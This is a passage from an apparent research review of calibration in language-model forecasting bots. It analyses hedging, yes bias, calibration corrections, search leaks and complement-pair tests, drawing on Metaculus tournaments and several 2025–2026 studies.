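Either hedging or a yes bias could produce that last error. Hedging with a reporting slope of 0.45 in log odds would turn 12% into 29%, and so would a yes bias that adds 1.1 to the log odds. High forecasts distinguish the two, because a hedger's forecasts of 70% come true more than 70% of the time. Metaculus describes the bots' calibration curve as lying below the line of perfect calibration, so events happened less often than the bots forecast. It calls this a positive bias that a simple adjustment could reduce. A yes bias fits that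 description better than hedging alone, though the bots may have had both. Each of the curve's five points is based on only about 23 questions, so 12% means that about three events happened when the forecasts implied six or seven. A calibrated forecaster would have a shortfall that large about one time in fifteen.

The bots' discrimination was also weaker. Their mean forecast was 21 points higher on questions that resolved yes than on those that resolved no, compared with 36 points for the Pros. Metaculus concludes that the bots knew less, but hedging also narrows this gap. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 80% to half of the questions and 20% to the rest. The gap is then 36 points, the same as the Pros'. If the forecaster hedges with a slope of 0.6, the forecasts become 70% and 30%, and the gap drops to 24 points even though the forecaster knows just as much. Murphy's measure of discrimination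 would not change, because it uses only the share of yes outcomes among questions given the same forecast.

The bots' worst mistakes are better evidence that they lacked knowledge. On the five questions where they did worst relative to the Pros, the bots forecast between 70% and 75%, the Pros forecast much lower probabilities, and all five resolved no. Hedging moves a forecast toward 50% but not past it, so it can't explain why the bots were above 50% on these questions.

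### Questions that should add up

Metaculus also tested for scope neglect, the failure to take account of size or quantity when judging something. It asked, for example, whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September 2024 would be

- above $1.5 trillion (A),
- above $2 trillion (B),
- above $1.5 trillion but no higher than $2 trillion (C).

Since A happens exactly when B or C happens, the probabilities of B and C should add up to that of A. For the Pros' median forecasts, the sum averaged 1.02 times the probability of A. For the bot team, it averaged 1.24 times, and most individual bots did much worse. A forecaster who ignored the amounts and gave all three questions the same probability would get a sum of 2 times the probability of A.

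The bots may have taken the amounts into account and still produced this result. Suppose the warranted probabilities are 60% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C. A hedger with a slope of 0.6 states 56%, 30% and 44%, so the ratio of B plus C to A is about 1.3. A yes bias with a shift of 0.3 gives a ratio of only about 1.1. Hedging alone could therefore explain the bot team's 1.24, as could the tendency, described in support theory, for the judged probabilities of an event's parts to total more than that of the whole. Lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the incoherence, because even a forecaster who knows nothing about cryptocurrencies can make the probabilities of B and C add up to that of A.

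### A calibrated bot with less knowledge

In the last quarter of 2024 one bot, pgodzinai, did so much better than the other 43 that it alone represented the bots against the Pros. Phil Godzin, a software engineer, built it to group related questions and answer them together, which helps with sums like the one above. He also told the models that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve yes, and that 0.5% is very different from 5%. For each question the bot collected eight forecasts, discarded the two most extreme and averaged the rest.

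The bot still made less extreme forecasts than the Pros. The lowest fifth of its forecasts averaged 7%, against 2% for the Pros, and the highest fifth averaged 76%, against 87%. But the bot's forecasts were well calibrated, so their narrower range reflected weaker discrimination (26 points, against the Pros' 44) rather than hedging, which the range alone could not have shown.

The bot's worst misses were also in the opposite direction from those of the previous round. On the five questions where it did worst relative to the Pros, it forecast 23% or less and the event happened. Some of its forecasts were extreme. It gave a 3% chance that Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year, apparently because it valued the company at $1.2 trillion when the actual figure was about $3.6 trillion. The Pros forecast 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot scored better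 than the Pros on this question despite its mistaken premise.

The underlying models may still have had a yes bias, which Godzin's instruction about the base rate may have offset. This bot may also be atypical, because Metaculus had picked it as the most accurate of 44.

### The 2025 rounds

In 2025 the bots fell further behind the Pros. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* cover 424 questions, of which the Pros answered 100. The table gives the bots' scores for every round in which they faced the Pros.

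| Round | Shared questions | Question types | Bots' score against Pros (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 113 | yes/no | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) |
| Q4 2024 | 96 | yes/no | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1) |
| Q1 2025 | 100 | mixed | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | mixed | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | mixed | −1.3 (−4.9 to 2.4) |

The 2025 rounds added numerical and multiple-choice questions, so the fall does not show that the bots' biases on yes/no questions had grown. In the second quarter the bots scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −14.8 on yes/no questions. The yes/no score is somewhat worse than either 2024 score but lies inside the 95% intervals of both. Metaculus also suggests that the Pros had improved with practice as a team.

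The bot makers' comments from that round give some anecdotal evidence about bias. One reported that models asked for forecasts to the nearest 1% generally gave them in steps of 5% or 10%, as the silicon crowd had. Another called positive bias "a major issue" and so did not submit any yes/no forecast above 50%. The bot then lost to competitors that answered those questions correctly. The mix of questions may partly explain the apparent bias. In the second quarter 80% of the yes/no questions resolved no, and forecasts above 50% will tend to do badly on such a set even without a bias towards yes.

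The tournaments measure whole systems, whose builders had often tried to correct these biases in advance. Metaculus's own bots all used one prompt, which has changed little since 2024. Its instructions were to describe how the answer could be no before how it could be yes, and to put extra weight on the status quo. Both probably favour "no". The builder of the bot that came eighth in the second quarter of 2025 capped its forecasts at both ends of the scale to limit losses from occasional overconfidence. Someone who saw only that bot's forecasts might attribute the lack of extreme values to the model rather than the code.

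### Spring 2026

Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions and almost closed the gap with the Pros. The median of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against the Pros, with an interval that includes zero. The Pros still did better on 64% of the shared questions, and nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of 11 analyses, notes that the Pros had outperformed the bots in every comparison up to then.

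The Metaculus report on this round compares scores but gives no calibration curve, discrimination figure or scope test. The early biases therefore can't be measured directly from the 2026 results, though the scores limit how large they could have been. On the 63 yes/no questions, the bots scored −2.51. In 2024, bots forecast 29% for events that happened 12% of the time, and an error of that size lowers the score by 8.3 points per question on this scale. If the bots had still made such errors on most questions, they could hardly have finished so close to the Pros.

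The bots could easily have had smaller biases. On events that warrant a forecast of 20% or 80%, hedging with a slope of 0.6 lowers the score by only 2.7 points per question, about the size of the bots' whole deficit on yes/no questions. A yes bias with a shift of 0.3 lowers it by less than one point. The deficit is consistent with forecasts that were hedged that much but otherwise contained about as much information as the Pros' forecasts, or with perfectly calibrated forecasts that contained slightly less.

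Metaculus reports that 67% of the yes/no questions in this round resolved no, but testing for yes bias would also require the bots' mean forecast on the same questions. Bot makers afterwards recommended ways to avoid overconfidence and disagreed about whether extremizing helps, which suggests that they did not see hedging as their main problem.

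## Tests on resolved questions: do forecasts need stretching or shrinking?

Researchers can quickly collect hundreds of forecasts by giving a model questions that have already resolved, then calculate which correction would have improved the forecasts most. The slope of the best-fitting correction is the most direct measure of hedging. It is above 1 when forecasts need stretching and below 1 when they need shrinking. Published slopes range from about 0.4 to 2.3, so even the direction of the correction differs between studies.

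*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of a system that supplied GPT-4 with news. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the test used more than 5,000 yes/no questions from five platforms, and that the system's Brier score approached the human crowd's. Li and colleagues add that its calibration did too. If the crowd was well calibrated, correcting the system's forecasts would have improved them little. Later researchers have used Halawi's questions to fit corrections and the method as a baseline.

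### Stretching o3's forecasts

The clearest evidence for stretching comes from the system that Alur and colleagues described in November 2025. They ran o3 ten times on each of 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, after the end of o3's training data, and let each run choose its own news searches. They then compared several corrections, and the table gives the Brier scores.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same questions | Fitted on Halawi's questions |
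|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremizing the separate runs | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed corrections use a slope of √3. For the middle column, Alur and colleagues left out each question in turn, fitted the correction to the rest and applied it to the one left out. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, and linear regression fits a straight line in percentage points.

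Platt scaling with the fixed slope lowered the score by 0.0064, or about 6%, and fitting the parameters lowered it by only another 0.0005. Parameters fitted on Halawi's questions kept a little over half of the improvement, so a correction still helped, but the best amount differed between the two sets of questions. Isotonic regression, the most flexible method, lost nearly all of its benefit when Alur and colleagues fitted it on a different set of questions.

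Some of the 0.0064 drop may not come from the slope. The uncorrected score of 0.1140 is for the plain average of ten runs, while 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, which includes the supervising model's revisions. Those revisions alone lowered the score to 0.1125, so if the corrected forecasts included them, the slope contributed 0.0049. Alur and colleagues describe applying Platt scaling to the average, but in one of their examples a forecast moves from 49.7% to 38.1%. A slope of √3 would move it only to 49.5%, which suggests that something else changed too.

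Most of the improvement came from forecasts in the middle of the scale, with the largest gains between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. This follows from the Brier score, in which misstating a probability adds the square of the error to the expected score. If a model hedges by exactly the amount that √3 corrects, it gives 69% to an event that warrants 80%, which adds 0.012 to the expected score. It gives 98.2% to an event that warrants 99.9%, which adds only 0.0003. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether models avoid values near 0% and 100%, because even a strong tendency to do so would hardly affect the score.

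Alur and colleagues also found that a slope of 2.27, which turns 70% into 87%, would have scored best on these questions. It would turn o3's 60% forecast for the corporate bond index into 72%, although the index had risen in only 61% of past months, and the 97% forecast on César Cielo's record into 99.96%. The evidence that the forecasts are hedged comes from the whole set of questions, and these two examples add little to it.

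### Superforecasters needed stretching too

ForecastBench also has forecasts from superforecasters, about eight per question. When Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the superforecasters' medians, the best slope was 1.72, which turns 70% into 81%. Much of the need for stretching is therefore not specific to language models.

The two slopes may have different causes. Unshared evidence should explain more of the superforecasters' slope than of o3's, because eight people have more varied information than ten runs of one model. Yet o3's slope is larger, at 2.27 compared with 1.72. If unshared evidence explains the superforecasters' slope but little of o3's, then o3 hedged considerably.

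A feature of the questions could also have raised both slopes. If it explains the superforecasters' entire slope of 1.72, the part specific to o3 would be 2.27/1.72, or 1.32, which turns 70% into only 75%. Alur and colleagues give no margin of error for either slope. The scores for √3 and for fitted parameters differ little, which suggests that a wide range of slopes would have done almost equally well.

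### Forecasts that needed shrinking

In July 2026, Li, Tao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported the opposite result in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They built a system called InfoDelphi, in which three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini read partly different documents, exchange arguments and forecast again. They tested it on 250 Polymarket questions that resolved between September and December 2025, and on 231 questions from FutureX, a benchmark of questions about future events. The models could not search and were given a fixed set of up to 20 documents for each question.

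On the Polymarket questions, the best Platt scaling had a slope of 0.562 and a shift of −0.508. On FutureX, the slope was 0.379 and the shift −0.408. The table shows how differently these corrections and the two from ForecastBench adjust the same stated forecast.

| Stated | o3 on ForecastBench | Superforecasters on ForecastBench | InfoDelphi on Polymarket | InfoDelphi on FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
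| 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 22% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% | 40% |
| 80% | 96% | 92% | 57% | 53% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 76% | 67% |

Each InfoDelphi correction leaves one forecast value unchanged and pulls all others towards it. That value is 24% for the Polymarket questions, of which 23.2% resolved yes, and 34% for the FutureX questions, of which 35.5% resolved yes. The fitted corrections therefore moved forecasts towards the base rate of each set, as we would expect if the model had given its evidence too much weight.

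Li, Tao and colleagues say that the fitted parameters differ substantially between the two sets. Sampling error could explain the difference in slope. If the forecasts' log odds had a standard deviation of about 1, each slope would have a standard error of roughly 0.15, and the gap between the slopes (0.562 and 0.379) would be less than one standard error of the difference. Even with that much sampling error, both slopes would be well below 1.

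The final system uses a simpler rule in place of Platt scaling:

corrected = 30% + w × (stated − 30%),

where w is 0.5 for forecasts above 30% and 0.8 for those below. A forecast of 80% becomes 55%, while 10% becomes 14%. Li, Tao and colleagues chose these numbers on the Polymarket questions, where the rule lowered the Brier score from 0.1647 to 0.1575. They then applied it unchanged to FutureX, where the score fell from 0.2212 to 0.2006. Even a Platt scaling fitted on the FutureX questions themselves reached only 0.2033.

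The rule treats the two sides differently because the model's errors were mostly on the "yes" side. On the Polymarket questions, leaving forecasts below 30% unchanged gave an even better score, 0.1558. A single slope cannot leave them unchanged, because a slope that lowers the high forecasts also raises the low ones, for example from 5% to 10%.

A Polymarket question on whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" during her appearance on *Saturday Night Live* on 18 October 2025 shows how such an error can arise. Two of the three copies had read an interview in which she used the word, and they forecast 68% and 72%. The third forecast 22%, on the grounds that any particular word is unlikely to come up in a short appearance. She did not say it. After the copies exchanged arguments, the two high forecasts fell to 28% and 24%, but when three copies all read every document, they settled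 on 68%.

### The same correction applied to other methods

To check whether InfoDelphi's forecasts needed shrinking because of its unusual design, Li, Tao and colleagues applied their rule to nine other forecasting methods, all run with the same model and documents. The rule improved all nine on both sets of questions. For Halawi's method, the score on the Polymarket questions fell from 0.1944 to 0.1693.

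The most informative of the nine is a version of Alur and colleagues' system with ten forecasting runs and a supervisor. Its description mentions no √3 step, so the shrinking was not simply undoing an earlier stretch. Shrinking improved its Brier score from 0.1897 to 0.1651 on the Polymarket questions and from 0.2764 to 0.2223 on FutureX. The procedure's forecasts thus needed stretching when it used o3 on ForecastBench, but shrinking with a different model, documents and questions.

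The uncorrected scores support the same conclusion without relying on the particular rule. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.1782 on the Polymarket questions and 0.2290 on FutureX, and all nine methods did worse than that on both. If each forecast is moved towards the base rate so that it keeps a fraction w of its original distance, the Brier score is a quadratic function of w with a single minimum. At w = 0 the score is that of the base rate, and at w = 1 it is the method's own. Since the second score is higher for all nine methods, each minimum lies below w = 0.5. Moving the forecasts more than halfway to the base rate would therefore have improved every method's score.

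This argument does not distinguish overconfidence from yes bias, because forecasts that are all somewhat too high can also score worse than the base rate. Lowering all such forecasts might work better than shrinking them. The fitted slopes show that lowering alone was not enough for InfoDelphi. Li, Tao and colleagues published no such slopes for the other nine methods.

They also tested whether the error depended on the low share of yes outcomes. They reweighted the resolved questions so that those resolving yes carried between 10% and 90% of the total weight, and estimated a new centre for the shrinking rule from 30 sampled questions. The rule helped at every base rate, which they take as evidence that the overconfidence comes from the model. But the new centre also reflects roughly how many questions resolve yes, and this information alone can improve the score. With 90% of the weight on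 yes outcomes, shrinking lowered the Polymarket score from 0.3703 to 0.2650, but always forecasting 90% would have scored 0.09, so the large improvement at that base rate is weak evidence about the model's confidence.

### One slope with a shift for each source

Murphy's system lies between these two cases. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search on 400 ForecastBench questions, half from prediction markets and similar sites and half from data series such as share prices and temperatures. Murphy fitted one slope for all questions and a separate shift for each source, because a single correction can make forecasts worse when they are rightly extreme.

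Murphy does not report the fitted slope, but the published scores suggest its direction. The original version of the paper scored forecasts as 100 minus the average miss in percentage points. Ordinary Platt scaling, with one slope and one shift, reduced the average miss from 19.0 to 16.9 points. Pulling forecasts towards 50% increases the average miss when most forecasts are on the right side of 50%, so the correction probably either stretched the forecasts or lowered them all. Using a separate shift for each source reduced the miss to 16.5.

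The same model gave a different result without search or tools. The ordinary correction barely changed its average miss, from 25.3 points to 25.5, and Murphy explains that it shrank extreme forecasts too much. Separate shifts reduced the miss to 21.8. In a revised version of the paper, calibration gave no statistically clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these differences are only tentative evidence about hedging.

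Murphy writes that the model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other data series that supplies ForecastBench's temperature questions. The correction cannot establish this difference, which would reconcile the results from ForecastBench and Polymarket. It uses the same slope for every source and changes only the shift, so it measures whether a source's forecasts were too high or too low, not whether they needed stretching or shrinking. In Murphy's default system, the DBnomics forecasts also came from a statistical tool rather than the language model, because the model handled seasonal data badly. The tool compared the date with similar past dates.

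### Polymarket questions without any news

In September 2026 Li and colleagues (a different group from the makers of InfoDelphi) published the test of models without news described earlier. They tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions but did not fit a correction. Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.012 on recent questions (95% interval 0.007 to 0.021). This doesn't show whether its forecasts needed stretching or shrinking, because squaring the errors removes their direction.

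The comparison with the base rate is more useful. On the recent questions, all four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from always stating the base rate. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.234, so by the argument from the parabola, its forecasts should have moved more than halfway to the base rate. The larger Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, slightly better than the base rate, so its forecasts should have moved almost halfway. Li and colleagues also cite a test by Lukas Nel (2025) on 300 questions from Kalshi, in which leading models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate.

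| Study | Forecaster | Questions | Correction | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | o3 with search | 498 from ForecastBench | Slope 2.27 | Stretch |
| Alur and colleagues | Superforecasters' medians | The same 498 | Slope 1.72 | Stretch |
| Li, Tao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, fixed documents | 250 from Polymarket | Slope 0.562, shift −0.508 | Shrink and lower |
| Li, Tao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, fixed documents | 231 from FutureX | Slope 0.379, shift −0.408 | Shrink and lower |
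| Murphy | Gemini 3.1 Pro with search | 400 from ForecastBench | One unreported slope, a shift per source | Unclear |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus, no news | About 1,500 recent ones from Polymarket | None fitted | Unclear |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, no news | About 1,500 recent ones from Polymarket | None fitted | Towards the base rate |

### How leaked answers favour stretching

A model that searches for news about a past question may find the answer, even if the search has a cutoff date before the question resolved. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, and it returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live price display on a web page. When they asked about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi with the same cutoff, the service used a later version of a Wikipedia article that included his rating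 in December 2024.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b appeared to beat the market on Alur and colleagues' own set of prediction-market questions, with a Brier score of 0.1076 against the market's 0.1106. Alur and colleagues disregarded the result after finding that 17% of the model's searches had leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the questions.

An example shows how much leaked hints can make a well-calibrated model appear to hedge. Suppose the model gives 80% to 1,000 events, of which 800 would normally happen. Now suppose leaked hints put the model on the right side for 570 of these events, but it still gave them only 80%. All 570 happen, along with 344 (80%) of the other 430, for a total of 914. Turning 80% into 91% requires a slope of 1.7, about the same as √3. On questions about the real future, that slope would make the model overconfident.

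Leaks can also hide most of a model's overconfidence. If only 85% of its 95% forecasts come true, the right slope is 0.59. If the test also includes an equal number of 95% forecasts based on leaked answers, all of them correct, then 92.5% of the combined forecasts come true and the slope rises to 0.85.

The known leaks seem too rare to explain o3's slope of 2.27 on ForecastBench. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of all search results contained later information. Their estimate relies on a language model that screened the results. The model missed 9 of 25 leaks in a manual check of 502 results, and the estimate accounts for such misses. In the example with 80% forecasts, leaks affecting 5% of the events would raise the slope only from 1 to 1.05.

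They also set every forecast with five or more suspected leaks to 50%, which they call a worst case. The Brier score rose by only 0.0007. But replacing one or two near-perfect forecasts would have had the same effect, so this test may have covered very few questions. They also did not refit the slope after making this change.

Murphy's filters were stricter. An audit found leaks in 1.5% of the search results that reached the model, but the filters had also removed 577 of 1,931 harmless results. Li, Tao and colleagues removed any document that might contain a leak, and they note that a search engine's current ranking may still favour pages that later events made relevant. Stricter filtering could explain only part of InfoDelphi's lower slope. Removing leaks can reveal existing overconfidence, but it makes a calibrated model overconfident only if the model also fails to allow for the news it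 has lost.

The choice of questions can also leak information. Alur and colleagues' market set contains markets that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. A market on whether something will happen by December can usually resolve in May only if it has already happened. Choosing questions by resolution date therefore favours yes outcomes among those with later deadlines. This mainly distorts the shift, but it can also make bold "yes" forecasts look better than they would in a live test.

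### What else could explain the disagreement

The amount of news available to the model probably matters. In August 2025 Alur and colleagues ran their system on markets that were still open, so the answers could not have leaked. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. A calibrated forecaster's expected score can't be above 0.25, so the forecasts without search were badly overconfident, or far too high or too low overall. By the same argument as before, they should have been moved more than halfway to 50%. The system normally stretches its forecasts by √3, which would have made these errors worse. The sample is small, but the model and the questions were the same with and without search.

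However, models without news are not always overconfident. Claude Opus had no news in the Polymarket analysis and was fairly well calibrated. InfoDelphi had up to 20 documents per question, and its forecasts still needed shrinking, even though it was told to start from a base rate and move back towards it when the evidence was weak.

The sources of the questions differ too. Only 76 of the 498 questions in Alur and colleagues' main test came from prediction markets. The other 85% were about data series, and many of these were about whether a value would be higher on a later date. According to Murphy, some of ForecastBench's sources have such extreme base rates that every method does well on them. One question is whether a vaccine for sepsis will exist by next month. A slope of 2.27 lowers a 20% forecast on such a question to 4%, which improves the Brier score by almost 0.04 if the answer is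 no. On questions about share prices, none of the methods Murphy compared did better than chance, so stretching those forecasts would make them worse. As with Kalshi's political and weather contracts, a single slope may not suit either kind of question.

Prediction markets attract questions whose answers are in doubt, and their prices already reflect public news. A model that finds a striking article about such a question may give the article too much weight, as two copies did with the Carpenter interview. This could explain why forecasts on Polymarket questions needed shrinking, but no one has yet fitted separate slopes to the same model's forecasts on market questions and on questions drawn from data series.

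Base rates can also distort the comparison, because the slope of 2.27 comes from a correction without a shift. If most questions resolve no, most forecasts will be below 50%, and stretching will lower them, as a shift correcting for yes bias would. Suppose a model doesn't hedge but has a yes bias of 0.3 in log odds. When it states 20%, the unbiased forecast would be 16%, and a slope of 1.22 makes the same correction. Some of o3's apparent hedging could therefore be yes bias. The InfoDelphi fits included a shift, so they avoid this problem.

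The models themselves are the hardest factor to judge. GPT-5.4 mini is newer than o3 but small, and it is the only model for which Li, Tao and colleagues compared forecasts before and after shrinking. They also ran InfoDelphi with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but published only the corrected scores. The results show no steady trend over time. GPT-4's forecasts were overconfident in dynomight's 2023 test, o3's needed stretching in 2025, and GPT-5.4 mini's needed shrinking in 2026.

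A fixed correction is therefore risky for a new model or a new kind of question. On InfoDelphi's Polymarket questions, a stated 80% should have been about 57%. A slope of √3 would raise it to 92% and more than double the expected penalty for the error, from 0.054 to 0.12. In a test from November 2026, discussed below with other evidence on averaging, √3 made forecasts worse.

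## Asking a question and its opposite: the evidence on yes bias

On resolved questions, a yes bias is hard to distinguish from the effect of using questions that mostly resolve no. Complement pairs avoid this problem by asking a model about an event and its exact opposite separately, and they don't require known outcomes.

### What the sum can detect

Suppose the warranted log odds of an event are L. Its opposite then has log odds of −L, because swapping p and 1−p turns the odds upside down. A forecaster with slope s and shift c states log odds of sL + c for the event and −sL + c for its opposite. Write P(x) for the probability whose log odds are x. Since P(−x) = 1 − P(x), the forecast for the opposite equals 1 − P(sL − c), so

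sum of the pair = 1 + P(sL + c) − P(sL − c).

If the shift c is 0, the last two terms cancel and the pair sums to exactly 100%, whatever the slope, so the sum can't be used to detect pure hedging. Because P(x) rises with x, the sum is always above 100% when c is positive and below 100% when c is negative.

Adding the stated log odds for a question and its opposite gives 2c, so the shift c can be calculated exactly. Subtracting them gives 2sL, where s is the slope and L is the warranted log odds. Because a pair gives only the product of s and L, no number of pairs can show whether a forecaster who says 70% and 30% should have said 80% and 20%.

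The excess over 100%, in percentage points, depends on the warranted probability and the slope as well as the shift. With a shift of 0.3 and no hedging, the pair sums to 115% when the warranted probability is 50%, but only to 105% when it is 90%. A slope of 0.6 raises the 105% to 110%, because it moves both answers towards the middle of the scale, where a given shift has more effect. Two models with the same shift can therefore have different sums.

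Random error moves the sum of the two probabilities away from 100% in individual pairs, but if the error is symmetric in log odds, these deviations cancel on average. The evidence for yes bias is therefore an average sum above 100%, which studies can't show if they report only the size of the deviations and not their direction.

### Keeping the two questions apart

A model that is shown its first answer can subtract it from 100 to get the second. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 how likely Donald Trump was to win various states in the 2020 US election, and how likely Joe Biden was. The sum of the two answers for a state differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points, compared with 25 points for people who had answered the same questions before the election. But GPT-5 was shown its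 last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it always had its forecast for one candidate when it made the forecast for the other.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range or not falling in it. They asked each question in a fresh session. They measured incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. This profit equals the largest change to any single answer when all the answers are made coherent and that largest change is kept as small as possible. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. When Andrews and Sarkar asked gpt-oss-120b about each event and its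 opposite in one query, its incoherence fell, and when they asked about all 14 events together, it almost disappeared.

The profit doesn't show whether a pair of answers sums to more or less than 100%, but it limits how large a yes bias could be. If a pair sums to 104%, at least one answer has to move by 2 points or more to bring the total to 100%, so gpt-oss-120b's pairs can have missed 100% by no more than about 0.4 points on average.

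### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, kept the sign. They wrote 60 short scenarios about study, work, business, health, public policy and everyday life. In one, a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar is about to take a final exam. A model gives the probability that the student passes as a whole number from 0 to 100 and, in a separate request, the probability that the student does not pass. Each model answered every question five or ten times. Its score is the average over scenarios of

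P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, and all 16 scores differed significantly from zero.

| Developer | Scores in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B +13.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, gpt-oss-120b +6.3 |
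| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2, Mistral Small +9.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Claude Opus 4.6 −5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |

The direction of the bias stayed the same when Cho and Koshiyama added a sentence of context, in tests of two models, and when they added a warning about optimism, in a test of one. In a wider comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied almost five times as much between models as between languages.

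The scores are modest. If GPT-5.4-mini's answers were near 50%, its score of 13.1 points would correspond to a shift of 6 or 7 points on each answer, or about 0.26 in log odds. An error of that size adds only about 0.004 to the expected Brier score.

A control experiment used 15 questions that stated the base rate, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated value, and the offset was zero. The models are therefore unlikely to have overlooked the word "not", since they would then have given 25% for rejection too. The result also counts against a fixed shift in every number a model reports, because a shift of 0.3 in log-odds would turn 25% into 31%. However, copying a number is easy, and the bias seems to arise when a model has to form its own probability.

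The results for gpt-oss-120b fit this explanation. It scored +6.3 on the scenarios, but its pairs summed to within about 0.4 points of 100% on the stock questions, where it could count past returns. The result for Mistral Small 3.2 shows that data did not affect every model the same way. Still, many forecasting questions come with a base rate, so the scenarios may overstate the yes bias in ordinary forecasts.

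Cho and Koshiyama treated answers of exactly 50 as refusals and left them out. These made up between 2% and 30% of answers, depending on the model. Including them changed no score by more than 1.3 points and reversed none. The omission matters more for measuring hedging, because answering 50 when the evidence supports 70% is a clear case of hedging.

Cho and Koshiyama replaced scenarios on which the models largely agreed, which may exaggerate the differences between models. They also reviewed the wording of any scenario whose paired probabilities missed a total of 100% by more than 20 points on average across models. This review may have removed some of the strongest cases of bias along with the badly worded questions.

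### Optimism or yes bias

The formula for the score simplifies to

P(success) + P(failure) − 100,

which treats success and failure alike. Suppose success warrants 60%, and an optimistic model says 75% for success and 25% for failure. It has raised one answer by 15 points and lowered the other by 15, so it scores 0. The paper's opening example of a distortion is a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. That model scores −15, which would make it more pessimistic than any of the 16 tested. The score measures yes bias, and optimism affects it only if it changes the two answers by different amounts.

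Cho and Koshiyama partly address this by splitting the score into each average answer's distance from 50%. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure. (Another passage in the paper gives 56.7% and 56.4%, which have the same total.) They describe this as inflation of both answers rather than optimism, which is right if the correct probability of success averages 50% in these scenarios, but the correct average is unknown. If it were 45%, the model would have overstated success by 12.3 points and failure by only 0.8, which would indicate optimism.

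The same figures do allow a comparison between models, because every model judged the same scenarios. Averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure) gives the probability of success implied by the two answers together. A yes bias raises P(success) and lowers 100 − P(failure), so averaging them largely cancels it. The table shows this combined estimate for the six models for which the paper gives both average P(success) and average P(failure).

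| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Implied success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

The scores span 21 points, but the implied probabilities of success span only 5. Claude Sonnet, the most "pessimistic" model, rated success slightly more likely than Claude Haiku and Gemini Pro did, although those two count as optimistic. Claude Sonnet gave low probabilities to both success and failure, so it leaned towards "no".

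### How the opposite is worded

*OptimismBench* forms its opposites with small changes, such as "passes" to "does not pass". In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether wording the opposite differently changes the sum of the two probabilities. They used 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. In one set, for example, the labels are that a premise makes a hypothesis definitely true, makes it definitely false, or does neither. They asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, whether a given label applied. They also asked the opposite question in two equivalent ways, as whether the label did not apply and as whether one of the other two applied.

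Because exactly one of the three labels is right, coherent answers must average 33.3% for single labels and 66.7% for their opposites. Comparing a model's averages with these values reveals hedging, which a question and its opposite alone can't do. Hedging should raise the average for single labels and lower it for their opposites, while a yes bias should raise both.

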